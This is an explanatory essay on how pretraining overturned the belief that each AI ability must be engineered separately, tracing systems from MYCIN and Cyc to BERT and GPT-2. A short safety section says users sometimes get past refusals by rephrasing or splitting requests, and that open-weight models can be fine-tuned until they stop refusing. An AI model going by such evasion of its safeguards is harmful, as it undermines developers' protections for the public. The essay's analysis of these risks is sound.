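# How pretraining overturned the assumption that AI abilities must be built one at a time

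## What does it mean to say that an AI ability must be built separately?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things people need intelligence for, such as translating a letter, playing chess or answering a question. The field began in the 1950s, and for most of its history, a machine that could do one of these things could do only that one. Researchers who wanted another ability started another project. Many of them came to think that AI has to work this way, with each ability needing its own design, data and engineers. That belief is the separate-engineering assumption. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can translate, write software and explain chemistry, have made it very hard to hold in its original form.

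The assumption matters for safety because it was reassuring. If every ability must be built separately, an AI can't have a dangerous one unless someone builds it.

An ability, or capability, is something a system can do when people prompt, equip and motivate it well enough, whether or not it usually does. For example, a chatbot that declines to write a computer virus may still be able to write one.

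As late as September 2016, a panel of seventeen experts wrote in the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* that each AI application takes years of focused research and a "careful, unique construction". They also wrote that none of the approaches they had considered pointed to a "general purpose" AI. This was a fair description of the systems people were then using, as the design of one of them shows.

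### One question, put to a machine of 2010

Suppose someone who reads only English wants to know which prime minister took his own life in 1993, and the answer is somewhere in a large collection of French documents.

FIDJI, a question-answering system from the LIMSI laboratory in Orsay, near Paris, could handle the French half of this job. Tannier and Moriceau (2010), in *FIDJI @ ResPubliQA'10*, used the same question, in French, to explain how the system worked:

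1. A parser (a program that works out the grammar of a sentence) turns the question into a set of relations. There is a person, that person is the subject of the verb "se suicider", the date is 1993, and the words "premier ministre" describe the person. The person's name is a blank.
2. A search engine takes the keywords of the question and returns documents, of which FIDJI keeps the first 15.
3. The parser goes through those documents, and another module picks the sentence that shares the most relations with the question. "Pierre Bérégovoy s'est suicidé en 1993" does well here, and his name fills the blank.
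4. That sentence doesn't mention that Bérégovoy was prime minister. So FIDJI searches the collection for some other sentence that calls him "le premier ministre", and accepts the answer once it finds one. A final module checks that the answer is of the right type, in this case a person.

People had to supply nearly every piece of FIDJI. To help with "why" questions, the team compiled by hand a list of about 100 words that signal things like causes. The system could not handle questions about opinions. When the team extended FIDJI from French to English, they wrote new rules for analysing questions and processing documents, though the other modules served both languages. The French rules identified the type of question correctly 86% of the time and the English ones 69.5%.

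FIDJI did poorly on a test of 200 questions about European legislation and parliamentary debates, giving the exact right answer to 14 in French. It found the right paragraph more often, but did so for more questions with the parser switched off (62) than with it on (57). The same parser had helped on other collections of text, but the long sentences and peculiar vocabulary of legal French made it slightly harmful here.

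FIDJI also did not translate, so our English reader would have needed a separate translator to use it. Other researchers at LIMSI had already added a translator to a question-answering system, though theirs worked in the opposite direction, taking French questions and searching English documents. Ligozat, Grau and colleagues (2006) reported in *Evaluation and Improvement of Cross-Lingual Question Answering Strategies* that the translation program Reverso turned the French for "How many inhabitants are there in France?" into "How much is there of inhabitants in France?" A question asking what UNITA is came out as "What UNITA?" The next module expected a verb after "What", so adding translation meant the team also had to loosen that module's rules for translated questions.

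The best systems of the period did much better than FIDJI, at least while they stayed in one language. Researchers compared them on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so that different systems face the same exam. Forner, Peñas and colleagues (2008), in *Overview of the CLEF 2008 Multilingual Question Answering Track*, describe one with 200 questions per language and human judges. A system from Synapse Développement, a company in Toulouse, got 56.5% right when the questions and the documents were both in French. When the questions came in English, its score on the French documents fell to 18.0%. Asked which is the largest bird in Africa, it answered "version", a word it had lifted from a note about an archived web page. Asked how many species of ostriches there are, it answered 500,000, which is roughly the number of plant and animal species in Costa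 Rica. (A competitor had scored 41.7% from English to French the year before, so the drop was not a law of nature. Someone had engineered the crossing better.)

Synapse's French score took a good deal of manual labour. *Cross Lingual Question Answering using QRISTAL for CLEF 2007* (Laurent, Séguéla and Nègre, 2007) reports that the company had enlarged its dictionary of proper names from 44,000 entries to 117,000 in a year, with people checking the candidates. The system still missed a question about the hour hand of a watch, because the relevant text was about a clock and the system's synonym dictionary did not link the two words.

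One advantage of building abilities separately was that engineers knew which part of the system produced each one. Synapse's engineers could sort their 92 failures by stage, and found that 57 arose where the system selects the best sentences. That year they also changed the interface of the module that analyses questions, which made it incompatible with a Portuguese module from a partner company, Priberam. They did not fix the mismatch in time to enter the Portuguese-to-French contest, but the rest of the system went on answering French questions as before. The episode shows that leaving out a module could remove one ability and leave the others intact.

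### The same question, put to a model of today

Today the English reader pastes a French article into a chatbot, types the question underneath in English, and gets an answer in English. The article and the question together are the prompt. The chatbot uses no separate translator, parser or answer extractor, and the reader can ask for the answer in Portuguese instead.

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions or text. A modern model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each small processing unit in a network affects the others. A large model has billions of weights. Nobody wrote it a separate rule for details such as how newspapers refer to prime ministers. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute how likely each possible next token is. The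 software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

Some parts of an AI system are still built separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. If the reader doesn't have the French article to hand, a search tool still has to find it, as in 2010. Models still make things up, and they do worse in languages with little text to learn from. But one set of weights now covers translating, parsing and extracting answers, which were three separate engineering problems in 2010.

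Those weights come from training, in which an algorithm runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the model's errors. Developers train the model in stages.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data, usually by guessing the next token. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

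Post-training is everything after that. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the training process rewards outputs that the developer wants and penalises those it doesn't. The reward may depend on human preferences, or on a program that checks whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. The latter is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

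FIDJI was a narrow system, meaning that its makers designed it for one task or a few very similar ones. A chess program is also narrow. A general-purpose system can perform a wide variety of tasks. The distinction is a matter of degree. It depends on what a system can do, so a general model is still general when a company uses it only for customer service.

### Three claims inside one assumption

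The separate-engineering assumption sounds like a single belief. It is really three, which people tended to hold together because each seemed to follow from the one before:

1. Each ability needs dedicated engineering.
2. Abilities therefore arrive one at a time, and on purpose.
3. Developers can therefore avoid a dangerous ability by not building it.

FIDJI fits all of them. Its abilities took work to build, its developers at LIMSI knew what they were adding, and there was no risk that it would gain an ability nobody had built, such as answering chemistry questions.

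The roboticist Rodney Brooks applied the same reasoning to the danger from AI in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), about a year before he joined the panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. He argued that to turn on people successfully, a machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools good enough to outmanoeuvre people, and a deep enough understanding of them to outwit them. He thought each of these would take hard work by thousands of scientists and engineers, and most likely centuries. Brooks also considered a shortcut, connecting the knowledge of IBM's quiz-playing system Watson to a robot such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, but wrote that nobody was really trying because the difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown.

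Brooks was relying on compartmentalization, which here means keeping abilities separate so that a system can have one without another. In 2014 this took no effort, since the vacuum cleaner had no information about people unless somebody programmed it in, and nobody had.

Both of the "therefores" in the list are weaker than they look, though. The conclusion that developers can avoid a dangerous ability by not building it could be false even if every ability did need its own team of engineers. Much useful knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Engineers who build a system that writes good software have also built a fair part of a system that writes malicious software, because the second ability isn't separate from the first.

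The conclusion could also be true even though the premise is false. Even if one training run yields hundreds of abilities that nobody planned individually, a developer might still be able to keep a particular one out, for example by removing the relevant material from the training data. The work would then fall to whoever wants the ability left out, rather than whoever wants it included. Adding an ability to FIDJI cost money and leaving it out was free, whereas a pretrained model acquires many abilities together and somebody has to work to exclude one.

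The middle claim combines two things, the timing of abilities and the intention behind them. A developer can aim at fifty abilities and get them all at once, or aim at one and get another as a by-product. Bengio and colleagues define "emergent capabilities" as those that arise unexpectedly during training and are hard to predict, even with full information about how the training was set up. If important abilities often arise this way, a list of what the developer intended is a poor guide to what the model can do.

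Pretraining has refuted the strong form of the claim, that every ability needs its own engineering project. The French question is enough to show this. A weaker form, that some abilities become reliable or expert only with targeted work, remains plausible, and Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. The safety case for separate abilities depends on two open questions: whether abilities still arrive one at a time and on purpose, and whether developers can still leave out a dangerous one.

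### Threats, and abilities left out on purpose

To judge whether leaving something out makes a system safer, we need to know what harm this is supposed to prevent. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm with an AI system, by what route, and which abilities that takes. For example, a person with no laboratory training might use a chatbot as a tutor to make a biological weapon. The chatbot would need to know a good deal about pathogens and give expert-level laboratory instructions, and the person would also need to get hold of the materials. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still holds such a person back.

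Capability-limiting design makes a system safer by ensuring that it lacks, or cannot use, certain abilities. To keep a would-be weapon maker from using a model as a tutor, a developer might remove texts with dangerous knowledge about pathogens before pretraining, in the hope that the model never learns what it would need to teach. This would hinder a malicious trained virologist less, because she has less need of a tutor. It might also considerably hinder a vaccine researcher who needs the same knowledge.

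The more common safeguard is to train the model to refuse without removing the ability. Refusals have become harder to get around, but users still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. The difference between refusing and being unable matters most for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer cannot recall it, and other people can run it unmonitored or fine-tune it until it stops refusing. If the knowledge was never in the weights, removing the refusals will not reveal it. Anyone who wants the ability has to train the model to have it, which may take a lot of work or only a little.

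## Why did researchers before 2015 expect to build each ability separately?

In the 1950s and 1960s, most AI researchers thought a machine's power would come from its methods of reasoning, so they hoped one good reasoning program could handle many kinds of problem. After trying this approach, researchers came to assume that each ability had to be built separately. They learned much of this from a program that did chemistry.

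### DENDRAL and the value of specific knowledge

In 1965, Edward Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and their colleagues at Stanford began DENDRAL, a program for working out the structure of organic molecules. Chemists did this using a mass spectrometer, which breaks up the molecules in a sample and records data on the fragments. The chemist then has to infer which arrangement of atoms would have produced those fragments.

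*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives the number of possible structures for a compound with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom. The limits of three-dimensional space allow 42,867,912 structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading mass spectra reduce it to 1,284,792, and some basic chemistry to 1,074,648. Adding rules for reading a second instrument, the nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, left one structure and helped far more than a faster computer would have.

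But the knowledge did not carry over to other problems. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that DENDRAL rivalled human experts at interpreting instrument data only for a small number of molecular families, the ones for which his team had supplied a specialist's knowledge. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1971), in *On Generality and Problem Solving*, observed that human expertise also hardly transfers between specialties, so a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. The general problem solver they had in mind was a variant of what people called the "big switch", a collection of specialist programs plus something to choose between them.

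### How an if-then rule worked

DENDRAL led to MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. It was an expert system, meaning a program that applies a store of specialist knowledge to give expert-level advice. MYCIN's store consisted mostly of if-then rules. Feigenbaum prints one of them, Rule 85, which in plainer words runs:

- IF the culture came from the patient's blood, and the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), and it is rod-shaped, and the patient's defences are weakened,
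- THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains how the program linked such rules using a method called backward chaining. MYCIN began with a goal, such as identifying the organism, and searched for rules whose THEN part would help reach it. It then tried to establish the IF part of each. If another rule could supply a missing condition, MYCIN moved back to that rule, and if the answer had to come from the patient's records, it asked the doctor.

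The 0.6 is the expert's confidence in the rule. When two rules pointed to the same organism with certainties x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x), so 0.6 and 0.4 gave 0.76. A doctor could type WHY to read the rule behind any question MYCIN asked.

Feigenbaum reported that in a preliminary evaluation, most of a panel of experts judged MYCIN's decisions to be the same as their own, or as good, in 90% of cases. But MYCIN had no medical knowledge beyond its rules. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the treatment ended.

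The team's next project, PUFF, diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. To build it, the engineers took a version of MYCIN, removed the rules about infections, and added 55 rules about lungs, drawn from less than 50 hours of interviews with one expert. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the expert about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the team counted a match. The same reasoning software could therefore handle infections or lung disease, depending entirely on which rules it was given, and people could read, edit or delete those rules.

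### The knowledge principle and its price

Feigenbaum summarized this as "in the knowledge is the power". Lenat and Feigenbaum later called it the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a system performs a task very well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use. They stressed the word "specific", claiming that only a small part of what an expert knows can be made general enough to apply across subjects without losing most of its power.

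If that is right, every new ability needs new knowledge, and someone has to supply it. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, but it was hard to get those rules from experts. As Feigenbaum put it, an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", so an engineer had to work through case after case with the expert and add or repair a rule whenever the program went wrong. Researchers called this difficulty the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

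Feigenbaum's group tried to have a machine learn the rules instead. Their program Meta-DENDRAL inferred rules from the spectra of known molecules. For one complex family whose theory chemists had not fully worked out, it found rules that were published in a major chemistry journal. This was machine learning, but the program filled in a format that people had designed for rules about molecules, so its results improved DENDRAL but didn't help MYCIN.

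By 1987 there were thousands of expert systems, in geology, finance, machine repair and many other fields. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that the dream of hooking hundreds of large ones together "fails to materialize", since each is a "separate, simplified, knowledge universe". They imagined a program that schedules machines in a factory where someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would see that the machine can still mill large parts, but not small ones that might fall through the hole. The program could not work this out, because the experts who helped build it had never needed to mention base plates.

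### Cyc: writing down common sense

Douglas Lenat thought AI programs lacked everyday knowledge. He and Feigenbaum wrote that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles, because it lacked the information that only living things get diseases. In 1984 Lenat began to supply such information by hand in a project called Cyc at MCC, a research company in Austin, Texas. A 1987 estimate put broad human knowledge at under a million entries, which would take about 200 person-years of work over a decade and cost $50 million.

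*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that, eleven years into the Cyc project, the team had put in a person-century of work and entered roughly a million common-sense assertions. One was that you have to be awake to eat. Another was that halving a lump of peanut butter gives you two lumps of peanut butter, but halving a table does not give you two tables. The team also had to record the contexts in which each assertion holds, because a statement like "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is false during heart surgery.

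Lenat argued that a machine could not get its basic knowledge by reading, because reading requires that knowledge. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators. (Sentence pairs like this later became a test for AI, the Winograd Schema Challenge.) Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together do not resolve such questions. People would therefore have to enter the first million facts before Cyc could learn from text, which he expected to begin in the mid-1990s.

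That handover never happened on nearly the scale he hoped for. He assumed that a system must understand a sentence before it can learn from it. Language models have since proved this wrong by learning a great deal from text without a hand-written foundation. But the assumption was sensible at the time, and neural networks, the alternative, looked unpromising. Lenat and Feigenbaum listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of researchers who wanted a simpler world than the real one. According to MIT Technology Review, the field had by then firmly decided that neural networks were a dead end. A 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that networks with only two layers could perform only the most basic functions.

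Lenat wanted a general system as much as anyone, but he expected to build it by engineering a million separate pieces.

### Minds as collections of parts

Psychology seemed to support this expectation. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that perception and language depend on modules, each of which handles one kind of input, runs quickly and automatically, and has little access to the person's other knowledge. His best evidence is visual illusions. Someone who has measured two lines and found them equal still sees the one with inward-pointing arrowheads as longer than the one with outward-pointing arrowheads.

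Fodor held that only part of the mind is modular, though people often cite him for the view that all of it is. He thought that reasoning and forming beliefs can draw on anything a person knows (a fact about botany might turn out to matter to a question in astronomy), so he was pessimistic about explaining them.

Minsky went further in *The Society of Mind* (1986), describing a mind as many small agents, each too simple to be intelligent. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder activates others that find a block, grasp it and put it in place, and these activate still simpler ones. On this view, intelligence comes from the variety of the agents and has no single principle behind it. In a later essay, *Logical vs. Analogical*, Minsky blamed the limits of contemporary machines largely on the search for "unified theories", and wrote that there is "no one best way to represent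 knowledge".

Even if Minsky was right about people, engineers wouldn't necessarily have to build each part of an artificial mind, because a single learning process can produce specialised parts. Both books are mainly about how a mind is organised, and they leave open how much of that organisation a designer has to supply. Researchers who already had specialised programs had little reason to dwell on that question.

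### A pipeline for one sentence

By the 2000s, language processing had largely moved from hand-written rules to statistical programs that learned from examples people had labelled, but engineers still built each ability separately. A typical system was a pipeline of stages, each passing its output to the next, and engineers chose the features (the clues the learning program could use) for each stage. Here is what such a pipeline would do with a 1987 newspaper sentence that Lenat and Feigenbaum discuss: "Texaco lost a major ruling in its legal battle with Pennzoil."

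| Stage | What it adds | Typical hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | "lost" is a verb, "ruling" a noun | word endings, capital letters, the tags of neighbouring words |
| Chunking | "a major ruling" is one phrase | the words and the tags from the previous stage |
| Named entity recognition | "Texaco" and "Pennzoil" are companies | capital letters, lists of known company names |
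| Semantic role labelling | Texaco is the loser, the ruling is what it lost | whether a phrase comes before or after the verb, the path between them in a diagram of the grammar |

An error in an early stage causes errors in later ones. Words ending in "-ing" are often verbs, so a poor tagger might label "ruling" as a verb, and later stages would then fail to identify "a major ruling" as the thing Texaco lost. Even after four stages, the system has no information about what a lawsuit is, or that "battle" here doesn't mean armed combat. Translating the sentence or answering questions about it required more components, each with its own features.

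### How widely did researchers believe it?

Nobody seems to have polled the field on this exact point, so the evidence is what prominent people wrote. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), an early report on the Cyc project, quotes John McCarthy, a founder of AI, complaining that expert systems were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind. In *Tiger in a Cage*, Feigenbaum (1993) wrote that the dream of a super-intelligent computer had been partially realised, "for narrow areas of human endeavor". The panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence still took much the same view in 2016.

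These researchers disagreed about a lot. McCarthy wanted to put common sense into formal logic, and Minsky thought no single formalism would be enough. But they were all describing machines that did one thing, and almost every working machine they could point to fit that description.

### The dissenters

In their 2008 paper *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston used one neural network instead of the pipeline for several of the jobs in the table above. The network represented each word as a list of numbers, which it adjusted during training, and all the tasks shared these lists. They also trained the network on a task that needed no human labels. They gave it snippets of Wikipedia, some with the middle word swapped for a random one, and trained it to score the genuine snippets higher.

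Three years later, in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) set out to avoid "task-specific engineering" and use mostly unlabelled text. The unlabelled text raised their network's score on named entity recognition from about 81.5 to 88.7 out of 100, close to the 89.3 of the best conventional system, which used hand-designed features. On semantic role labelling, the network remained a few points behind.

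By 2011 there was good evidence that a network could find most of the features by itself, which cast doubt on the need to design them by hand. But the system still did only the tasks its makers had chosen, and each task still needed its own labelled examples and output layer.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter dissented on paper. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gives a formula for it:

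Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game of chess or a maze. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate (with rewards that stay within a fixed limit), and simple environments count for more. Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and picks the action with the best expected reward. It uses this procedure in every environment, with no separate module for chess or language.

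AIXI would also need unlimited computing power. Feigenbaum could have answered that nobody doubted search would succeed in principle, and that the whole difficulty was having 42,867,912 structures to search. Legg and Hutter showed that general intelligence is a coherent goal with a compact definition, but not that anyone could achieve it.

The two sides argued most directly in late 2008, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thought intelligence depends mostly on architecture, meaning a few deep insights into how to learn and reason. A project that had those insights might quickly pull far ahead of all others. The economist Robin Hanson expected AI to come from a great deal of accumulated content and many modest innovations, spread across many teams. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he pointed out that Lenat himself had earlier built Eurisko, the program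 whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected, and had concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of content.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later retrospective, quotes Hanson as writing that he would "expect serious AI attempts to import Cyc's knowledge" if knowledge was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought. The developers of today's leading language models did not build them that way. One reader of the retrospective commented that Hanson's model required custom engineering for each skill, and so had no room for deep learning at all. I think that is too harsh, because Hanson allowed that other architectures might work better than Cyc's and expected a system with enough hand-coded knowledge to start reading for itself.

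Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson to being right about whether each ability needs its own engineering. A general way of learning content did turn out to exist, and developers usually train a new model from scratch instead of passing hand-built knowledge from project to project. Hanson was right that content matters enormously, since language models learn from far more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. He was also right that many small improvements by competing teams would drive much of the progress. The Knowledge Principle was partly right too. Competent systems do contain a vast amount of specific knowledge, but people did not have to enter it fact by fact.

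### Forty-nine games, forty-nine networks

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in February 2015, described DQN, a system that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Volodymyr Mnih wrote the paper with colleagues at DeepMind in London, including Legg, who had co-founded the company, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked with Collobert and Weston on the 2011 paper.

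DQN's network takes in the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. For each possible joystick action it puts out a number, Q, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action now and playing well afterwards. At first the estimates are worthless. After each move, the training algorithm compares the estimate for the chosen action with a slightly better-informed one:

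r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The term r is the reward for the move, based on the change in the game's score. The rest of the target is the network's estimate for the best action a′ in the new situation s′, multiplied by γ = 0.99 so that later rewards count a little less. The algorithm adjusts the weights to move the old estimate closer to the target, and repeats this over 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play.

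DQN used the same architecture, learning algorithm and settings for all 49 games, with no rules or features designed for particular games. It reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, it learned to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the wall. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must do many things right before earning any points, it scored almost nothing.

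This was strong evidence against the idea that each ability needs its own design. It barely challenged the idea that abilities are built one at a time, because Mnih and colleagues trained a new network from scratch for each of 49 games. The network that had learned *Breakout* could not play *Pong*.

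## Which experiments showed that one training run could yield many abilities?

Each of DeepMind's Atari networks started with random weights. Later in 2015, two researchers at Google tried a different start.

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), Dai and Le trained a recurrent network to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Such a network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it as a list of numbers. When trained only on 25,000 labelled reviews from IMDB, it misjudged 13.5% of the test reviews. Dai and Le then tried training the network first to read a whole review and reproduce it from the summary, which needs no labels, and then training the same network on the labelled reviews. The error rate fell to 7.24%, just below the previous record of 7.42%.

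The same recipe worked for sorting newsgroup messages by subject and Wikipedia entries by category. On short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, pretraining on 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon film reviews cut the error rate from 20.3% to 16.7%. Dai and Le also tried pretraining the network to predict the next word. On the IMDB reviews this did slightly worse than reproducing the text, and they suggested that next-word prediction was too short-term a goal. (Nearly all the chatbots people use today started with it.)

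This method could be used for many tasks, but each task still had its own network and its own labelled examples. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, later objected that it also needed millions of documents from the task's domain to work well.

### The sentiment neuron

Two years later, a team at OpenAI found an ability that nobody had trained for directly. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, roughly the next character.

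The network's running summary consisted of 4,096 numbers, or units. The team found one unit that tracked how favourable the review had been so far. They sorted the IMDB reviews using a cutoff on this unit alone and got 92.3% right. Using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.88%, so nearly everything the network had retained about sentiment was in a single number. The best specialised method of the time scored 94.09%.

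The unit also affected what the network wrote. When the team held it at its positive value, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" When they held it at its negative value, one result was a complaint about a package that arrived blank and without a barcode.

The team had chosen product reviews because they hoped the network would pick up sentiment, so the result was not a complete surprise. But the training rewarded only correct guesses about the next character. Nobody had labelled the Amazon reviews as happy or unhappy for the network, or designed a unit to tell them apart. This was early evidence that a network could develop an ability nobody had built into it.

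The ability did not extend far beyond the training data, though. On a large set of Yelp reviews, which cover businesses rather than products, the network was slightly less accurate than a simple classifier based on words and short phrases (95.22% against 95.64%). It was also poor at judging how close two sentences were in meaning when they came from captions, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish".

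### A test that was supposed to need common sense

Sentiment is a fairly easy thing to pick up from text, because words like "awful" give it away. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern had designed a test without such giveaways in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). They named it after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had used a sentence much like Lenat's one about the police and the demonstrators. A well-known item goes like this:

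- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big. What is too big?
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small. What is too small?

The answer is the trophy in the first case and the suitcase in the second. People find this trivial, but the two sentences have the same grammar, so a parser can't tell them apart, and counting how often "trophy" or "suitcase" appears near "big" shouldn't help much either. The reader seems to need to know that an object fits into a container only if it is smaller than the container. Other schemas depend on other everyday facts, such as facts about fear, gratitude or falling trees, so a programmer couldn't prepare for them by writing a few rules about containers. Levesque and his colleagues concluded that a machine would need common-sense knowledge, and some ability to reason with it, to do well.

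Guessing gets half of the schemas right. At a 2016 competition, the best program scored 58% on a qualifying round of similar pronoun questions, and no program qualified for the round that used the schemas.

### 2018: shared pretraining, separate fine-tuning

Four systems then made pretraining the normal way to start a language project. *Deep contextualized word representations*, by Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), introduced the first, ELMo. Howard and Ruder introduced ULMFiT. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, introduced OpenAI's GPT, now called GPT-1. *BERT*, by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), introduced Google's system of the same name, which was the most successful of the four.

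| System | Pretraining text | What each new task still needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | about 30 million sentences | a model designed for that task, which took ELMo's output as extra input | best scores on all six tasks tried |
| ULMFiT | 28,595 Wikipedia articles | fine-tuning on text of the right kind, then on labelled examples | 18–24% fewer errors than the previous best on most of six tasks |
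| GPT-1 | over 7,000 unpublished books | fine-tuning on labelled examples, with a small new output layer | best scores on 9 of 12 datasets |
| BERT | books and Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words | fine-tuning on labelled examples, with a small new output layer | best scores on all eleven tasks tried |

ELMo was the most conservative approach, because engineers could keep their specialised models and feed them the internal states of a pretrained network as extra input. This improved results on some of the tasks that had been separate stages in the old pipelines. For example, the score on semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom) rose from 81.4 to 84.6.

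GPT-1 replaced the specialised models with a transformer, a type of network that relates each token directly to the earlier ones instead of compressing them all into a running summary. To make the same network handle different tasks, the team turned every task into strings of tokens. For a multiple-choice question, they made one string for each possible answer, containing the passage, the question and that answer, and trained the network to score the correct string highest. Without pretraining, the average score on eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9.

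BERT was pretrained to fill in blanks. The training program picked 15% of the tokens, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1. Fine-tuning the pretrained network for any one of the tasks took at most an hour on a Cloud TPU, an AI processor that Google rents out.

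An hour is much less than the year Synapse had spent enlarging its dictionary. But Devlin and colleagues still ended up with a separate fine-tuned model for each task, and someone still had to choose the task and collect examples. By the end of 2018, it was clear that abilities could share most of their engineering, but in practice people still built them deliberately, one at a time.

The GPT-1 team also tried a few tasks with no fine-tuning at all. To test for sentiment, they added the word "very" to the end of a review and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. For Winograd schemas, they replaced the pronoun with each candidate and compared how likely the model found the rest of the sentence. With the trophy, this means comparing

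P("is too big" | "… because the trophy") with P("is too big" | "… because the suitcase")

and choosing whichever noun gives the higher number. Performance on these tasks rose steadily as pretraining went on, although no one was training the model to do them. (BERT's record says little about the schemas. GLUE included a Winograd task, but Devlin and colleagues left it out of their average because they considered the dataset problematic.)

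### GPT-2: no training on the task

OpenAI made this side experiment the focus of its next model, GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) wanted a model that could do many tasks without a labelled dataset for each. They collected about 8 million web pages by following links that users of the discussion site Reddit had voted up. Then they trained GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next token.

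The GPT-2 team reasoned that people on the web often perform tasks in passing. One page in their collection quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A model that predicts such pages well has to learn a little translation. To get GPT-2 to do a task, the team wrote text that the right answer would naturally continue. For a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and had the model continue the text.

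GPT-2 was best at tasks close to its training. It set records on seven of eight tests of predicting text, including text from sources it had not trained on. It also scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage. That matched or beat three of four earlier systems that had trained on over 127,000 example questions, but people score about 89. GPT-2 often used crude shortcuts to answer, such as responding to any "who" question with a name from the passage.

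Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked from the article at random. They also got details wrong, like how many cars had been in a crash. On factual questions without a passage to consult, GPT-2 was right 4.1% of the time. It thought the largest American state by land area was California. (The questions were not easy. Alec Radford, who had considered himself good at trivia, tried 100 of them and got 14, or 17 by his own more generous count.)

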